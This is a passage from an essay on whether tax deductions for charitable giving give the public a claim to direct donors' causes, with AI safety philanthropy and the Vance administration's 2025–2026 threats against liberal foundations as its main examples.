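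*Philanthropy's Power Problem* (Stanford Economic Review, 2026) takes the opposite view, that the tax code has turned philanthropy into a public–private partnership "without public consent." Taken literally, that is wrong, because Congress has voted on the deduction many times since 1917, most recently when it added the floor and the 35% cap.

A better objection is that a majority can approve an undemocratic rule. In *The Dual Subsidy Theory of Charitable Deductions*, the tax scholar Benshalom (2009) imagines a law that gives every Ivy League graduate two votes in presidential elections. Even if Congress passed it by a large majority, it would be undemocratic. Benshalom thinks the deduction has a similar fault, because it lets rich taxpayers direct more public spending than poor ones. The example shows that majority approval isn't enough to make a rule democratic. But the comparison with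 the deduction holds only if forgone tax is public spending, so it depends on the disputed second step of the argument.

Theodore Lechterman, a political philosopher, challenged Saunders-Hastings with the ratification argument in his review of her book on philanthropy. He suggested that Americans who don't vote for a larger state role in schools or health care may be saying that these needn't be under collective control. In *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Saunders-Hastings answers that the communities philanthropy affects do complain about it, and that a national election authorizes it too indirectly to justify dismissing their complaints. She seems right about elections, since hardly anyone chooses a senator for their position on the charitable deduction.

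The ratification argument, like Brody and Tyler's, is therefore a reply to critics who think donors already have a duty to consult the public, but not to critics who want Congress to set new conditions, as it did for foundations in 1969.

### The deduction as a ballot

Levmore (1998), in *Taxes as Ballots*, defended the deduction by treating the donor's choice as part of the public's say. As Benshalom explains, taxpayers vote with their dollars on which charities deserve public funds. A top-bracket donor who gives $100 to an AI safety charity directs $35 from the general budget to it. Donors also spend their own money, which discourages careless choices and gives them a reason to monitor the projects they fund. The government can also learn from their gifts which public goods people think it is neglecting.

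If this is how the deduction works, a public vote on the same money would amount to counting the ballots and then overruling them.

But some people get far more ballots than others. Someone in the 12% bracket who itemizes and gives $100 directs $12 of forgone tax. The founder directs $31 million, as much as 2.6 million such donors combined, even though the founder's subsidy rate is only a quarter of theirs. Many donors have no income tax to save, so they get no ballot.

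Benshalom accepts that the ballots have some value, because majority voting is bad at reflecting the different things people want from public spending. He concludes that tax relief should be equal for everyone and capped, so that donors can adjust the majority's decisions but not override them. Reich's flat credit would do something similar. Lechterman would go further for groups that try to shape public debate. Those groups could accept only vouchers, so a founder could no longer write a large check to an AI advocacy group. Every citizen would get the same number of vouchers, and anyone could buy more at a price that rose with each purchase.

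AI safety shows both the appeal and the weakness of Levmore's idea. The field could get started without winning over Congress, even though few voters had heard of it, but the donations that served as ballots came largely from a few very rich people.

### Reich's defense of foundations

Reich is the best-known critic of the tax subsidy for foundations, but he has also written one of the strongest arguments against letting the public choose foundations' grants. He thinks foundations can serve democracy through pluralism and discovery. Pluralism means that many funders with different ideas of the public good will support a wider range of organizations than a majority would. He considers discovery the better justification.

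In the discovery argument, voters in a democracy know what they want, such as better schools, but not how to get it. Finding out takes experiments, and many of them will fail. Politicians face voters within a few years, so they have little reason to back a project that may produce nothing for twenty. Companies need to show a profit. A foundation with an endowment can wait, and nobody can vote it out after a failure. If an experiment works, the foundation offers it to the government, which can adopt it and answer to voters for it from then on.

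Reich's main example is Andrew Carnegie, who helped pay for more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917. Towns had to contribute public money, usually 10% a year. Reich says the libraries "successfully auditioned for inclusion in public budgets" because, when the program ended, people valued them enough to want their towns to take them over.

Letting the public choose causes would remove the independence that makes this possible. Voters and officials would bring back the short horizons and fear of failure that the foundation was supposed to avoid. Reich's reply to his critics in Boston Review, *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, gives two examples of politics intruding on publicly funded work. One is the outrage over a federal arts award to Andres Serrano, who had photographed a crucifix in urine. Reich says the money came from the National Endowment for the Humanities, but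 it came from the National Endowment for the Arts. The other is a Senate vote to cut off nearly all of the National Science Foundation's support for political science.

Saunders-Hastings proposed that the government pay for discovery through grants open to all citizens, with the winners chosen by a jury or by lot. Reich answered that this sounded no different from the existing federal endowments. His answer is a little hasty, since jurors picked at random don't need to be reelected. But Congress would still control the jury's budget, and Reich's examples show what it can do with that power.

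He also claims that foundations can make discoveries more cheaply than the government because most of their money is private. This is doubtful for a donor who saved 73 cents on the dollar, but plainly true for the founder who saved 3 cents, whose failed experiments cost taxpayers almost nothing.

#### Whether AI safety fits the argument

Coefficient Giving began funding work on AI risk in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release made AI an everyday political issue. Britain set up a government AI safety institute in 2023. That sequence looks like one of Reich's auditions, although it would be hard to show how much the early grants contributed.

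The fit is closest for technical research. Most people presumably want AI systems that don't deceive their users, and researchers need to find out how to build them. The fit is looser when a donor funds a campaign for a particular law. Reich doesn't object to advocacy if it wins over citizens and officials, but a donor who funds it is helping to decide what the public wants as well as how to get it.

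The discovery argument also gives donors duties, because nobody can learn from a failed experiment that a foundation keeps quiet about. Reich compares foundation staff to tenured professors, who are free to take risks but publish their work and face criticism from their peers. An AI safety donor who relies on this defense should therefore accept the weak forms of say and publish failures along with successes. Reich's argument gives less support to the tax break itself, since he doubts that foundations need all their present subsidies to do this work.

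He admits that he doesn't know whether foundations do enough of it to justify what they cost the public. LaMarche thinks they are mostly timid. John Tyler, Brody's co-author, suggests a reason in his response to Reich's book: foundations draw attacks whenever they try something bold, so they may already be too accountable for discovery to flourish. Tyler also objects that a foundation can't impose a policy, since elected officials have to agree to it. This fairly corrects some of the rhetoric about foundations' power, but it doesn't explain why donors should have so much more opportunity than other citizens to persuade those officials.

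### Kramer on informal accountability

Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, one of the country's largest, answered Reich in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*. He argued that accountability means being vulnerable to other people's opinions and power, and that elections are only one way to create it. He thinks federal judges, who hold office for life, still pay attention to public opinion because they care about their reputations and fear a backlash in Congress. Foundations are more vulnerable than judges because Congress can rewrite their rules at any time and the tax authority can investigate them.

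If he is right, step 4 of the tax-subsidy argument is overstated. There is some evidence for his view in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving reportedly worries about its reputation when advocacy becomes politically charged.

Reich accepts that reputation restrains foundations but doesn't welcome it, because a foundation that fears embarrassment will avoid projects that might fail. LaMarche doubts the restraint is very strong. When he joined Atlantic Philanthropies, The New York Times and the Financial Times each had reporters who specialized in philanthropy, but six years later neither did. Foundations now pay for some of the journalism that might investigate them. Transformer, for example, has criticized the secrecy of AI safety political groups, but readers have reason to wonder whether it would be as tough on Coefficient Giving, its main donor.

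Informal accountability also depends on who can punish a foundation. A foundation that fears Congress and the tax authority will listen most to the people who control them, whose wishes may have little to do with what most of the public wants.

### Reordering an AI safety donor's priorities

Suppose taxpayers helped pay for the $30 million that FAR.AI raised in 2025, and that most of them would rather have spent it on cancer research. Their share of the cost gives them good reason to ask whether FAR.AI is a real charity, whether insiders profited, and where the money went. But it doesn't entitle them to move the money to cancer research, because the tax break was open to gifts for either purpose and Congress left the choice to the donor. If taxpayers want more cancer research, they can ask Congress to fund it by cutting the deduction for everyone.

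If the public did choose, it might not spend less on AI safety. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth said they were more excited than concerned. The survey is more than a year old, and Pew didn't ask respondents how they would divide charitable money. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only rich donors care about AI safety and voters would stop funding it.

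Voters might well want a different kind of AI safety work than donors do. People who worry about losing their jobs or about fake videos could vote for a larger budget but spend little of it on deceptive models. A donor who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone would then be outvoted on priorities even though total spending rose. So neither side should support or oppose public choice on the assumption that it would shrink the field.

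Giving the public a say also raises the question of which voters should choose. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that Americans are a small and unusually rich part of the world's population, and that only about 1.2% of their government's spending goes to foreign aid. An accident with an advanced AI system could harm people in any country. The lost tax revenue gives American taxpayers a claim, but it doesn't make them representative of the people at risk.

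### How officials have used the subsidy claim

JD Vance used a version of the tax-subsidy argument in 2021, when he was running for the Senate and had not yet held office. He complained to the television host Tucker Carlson that the Ford and Gates foundations and Harvard's endowment enjoyed "preferential tax treatment." According to The Week's *Tucker Carlson wants an IRS targeting scandal of his own*, he then asked why the government didn't seize the Ford Foundation's assets and give them to people he said its agenda had harmed.

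Vance's later proposals were more conventional. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *J.D. Vance and His Many Philanthropy Grievances* reports that in 2023 he sponsored a bill to raise the tax on the richest colleges' investment gains from 1.4% to 35%, and that he wanted foundations with more than $100 million to pay out more. *JD Vance is Right* (2024), an op-ed in The Hill, conceded that his language had gone too far but agreed that big foundations should have less power. The left-wing Institute for Policy Studies wants a similar payout rule. Vance cited tax breaks to defend both a general payout rule and the seizure of one foundation's assets, though the two would give the public very different kinds of say.

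#### The remarks of September 2025

On September 15, 2025, Vance, by then vice president, hosted the podcast of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist whom a gunman had killed the previous week. NOTUS's *Vance Promises Crackdown on Liberal Groups* reports that he named the Ford Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Foundations as likely targets. He accused them of funding an article in The Nation that he said justified Kirk's death. The Daily Wire's *Liberal Foundation Called Out By JD Vance Has Stake In AI Company* quotes him saying that the two foundations "are literally subsidized by you and me, the American taxpayer."

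Both foundations get generous tax treatment. So does Turning Point USA, the charity Kirk founded, and so do thousands of others across the political spectrum. The subsidy therefore can't explain why Vance singled out these two.

The claim about the article was much weaker. The Nation replied that Open Society had never supported it and that Ford was not currently supporting it. Vance's spokesman pointed to $100,000 that Ford gave the magazine's internship program in 2019, and to an Open Society donation to a nonprofit once associated with the magazine. Neither gift shows that the foundations paid for an article in 2025. Even at 73 cents on the dollar, taxpayers' share of the Ford grant would have been $73,000, or about a twentieth of a cent per individual tax return.

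More than 100 foundations responded with an open letter that condemned political violence and defended their freedom to give (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *100-Plus Foundations Stand United as White House Goes on the Attack* (2025)). They had reason to worry, because members of the administration and their allies had threatened to revoke liberal grant makers' tax-exempt status, according to the magazine's *Facing Free Speech Threats, Foundations Prepare for Next Volley*.

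#### From speeches to tax enforcement

A year later, the threat had become more specific. In a September 2 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators asked the Treasury secretary and the head of the IRS about a New York Post report. According to the Post, Treasury officials were reviewing the tax-exempt status of Open Society, the Southern Poverty Law Center and other left-leaning groups, and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections.

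The senators connected this to a September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism, which they say treats views such as "anti-capitalism" as grounds for suspicion. They also cited section 7217 of the tax code, which bars senior executive branch officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, with up to five years in prison for a willful violation. The letter shows how easily a complaint about subsidies could become a means of punishing opponents, though it concerns reported plans and isn't evidence that the IRS has revoked anyone's exemption.

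General rules are harder to use in this way because they also bind the officials' friends. House Republicans have pressed progressive groups to disclose their donors, and *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills* (Cohn, 2026) describes their push in July for disclosure of foreign funding. That same month, CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money* reported that Freedom 250, a group linked to Trump, had staged the country's birthday celebrations with tens of millions of dollars whose sources it didn't have to reveal. A disclosure law that covered all such groups would have revealed Freedom 250's donors too.

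#### Whether "the public" means the government

When a donor takes a deduction, all taxpayers lose revenue, including those who voted against the president. An official who punishes one foundation in their name is using a claim that belongs to all of them, and most of them never asked for the punishment. Congress has much more legitimacy to speak for taxpayers when it passes a rule that applies to every foundation, and courts can check that the rule is lawful. Even then, a narrow majority may represent the public poorly.

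Collins and colleagues want the government to demand more of foundations, but they also accuse the president of using the government to persecute his perceived enemies. These positions are consistent because a 10% payout rule would apply to conservative and liberal foundations alike. The power to approve grants would be much easier for officials to abuse.

Lechterman sees this danger as a reason to keep subsidies for giving. They let civil society raise money without asking officials for it, which matters most when a government is threatening basic liberties. The Philanthropy Roundtable calls the deduction and the exemption "fences" against government interference. But officials can also threaten to take an exemption away. The owner of an LLC has no exemption to lose, so is harder to intimidate this way.

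AI donors could be drawn into these fights too. The Daily Wire's article was mainly about Anthropic, which had angered officials by restricting how law enforcement could use its models. The article suggested that the Ford Foundation's shareholding might strengthen officials' suspicions of political bias, though Anthropic said Ford owned a tiny fraction of the company and had no influence over it. If holding a few shares in an AI company can attract this kind of attention, paying for a campaign to regulate AI certainly could.

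### Removing the subsidy

Imagining a gift without a tax break can show whether the break is what a critic really objects to. Suppose a founder sells $1 billion of shares, pays $238 million in tax, and gives the remaining $762 million to AI safety groups without claiming a deduction. A critic who objected only on taxpayers' behalf should be satisfied, or almost satisfied, with this gift.

Reich's concern does not depend on the tax break. He writes that big philanthropy is an exercise of power "whether tax subsidized or not." A defender of philanthropy can reply that all spending exercises power, and that it is perverse to scrutinize a donation more closely than a yacht. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post answers this well, arguing that a person can enjoy only so many yachts but can usefully spend any amount on changing the world, so giving has more potential to affect everyone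 else.

Kramer would add that the subsidy is hard to remove completely. Rich people who give nothing away also benefit from low tax rates on capital gains and from estate planning, and they have to disclose less than foundations do. In his view, the problem Reich describes is wealth, which abolishing foundations would not remove.

Without the tax break, the charitable-purpose test and the payout rule would lose their main justification, and disclosure would be justified mainly when the money is meant to influence laws or elections. A limit on a foundation's lifespan might still be justified, because the law would still be enforcing a dead donor's instructions. Letting the public choose the causes would be even harder to defend, because the public would be directing private spending that had been fully taxed.

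Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman both object to the control donors have, and their objections don't depend on how much tax the donors save. Saunders-Hastings argues in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) that elite influence can be undemocratic even when the donor means well and bypasses formal politics. Her example in the Prindle interview is the Gates Foundation, which offered to help states apply for federal education money if they adopted its priorities for schools. Lechterman holds that citizens should decide matters of basic justice together, however good a job a donor might do.

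The owner of a philanthropic LLC who turns down a deduction therefore answers only the complaint about tax. Suppose an LLC offers to pay for a state's AI safety office on condition that the state adopts the owner's preferred rules. The offer resembles the Gates Foundation's and is open to the same objection, even if the owner has paid tax on every dollar. If the LLC instead pays for research on deceptive models and publishes the results, officials can ignore them, and both theorists would have much less to object to.
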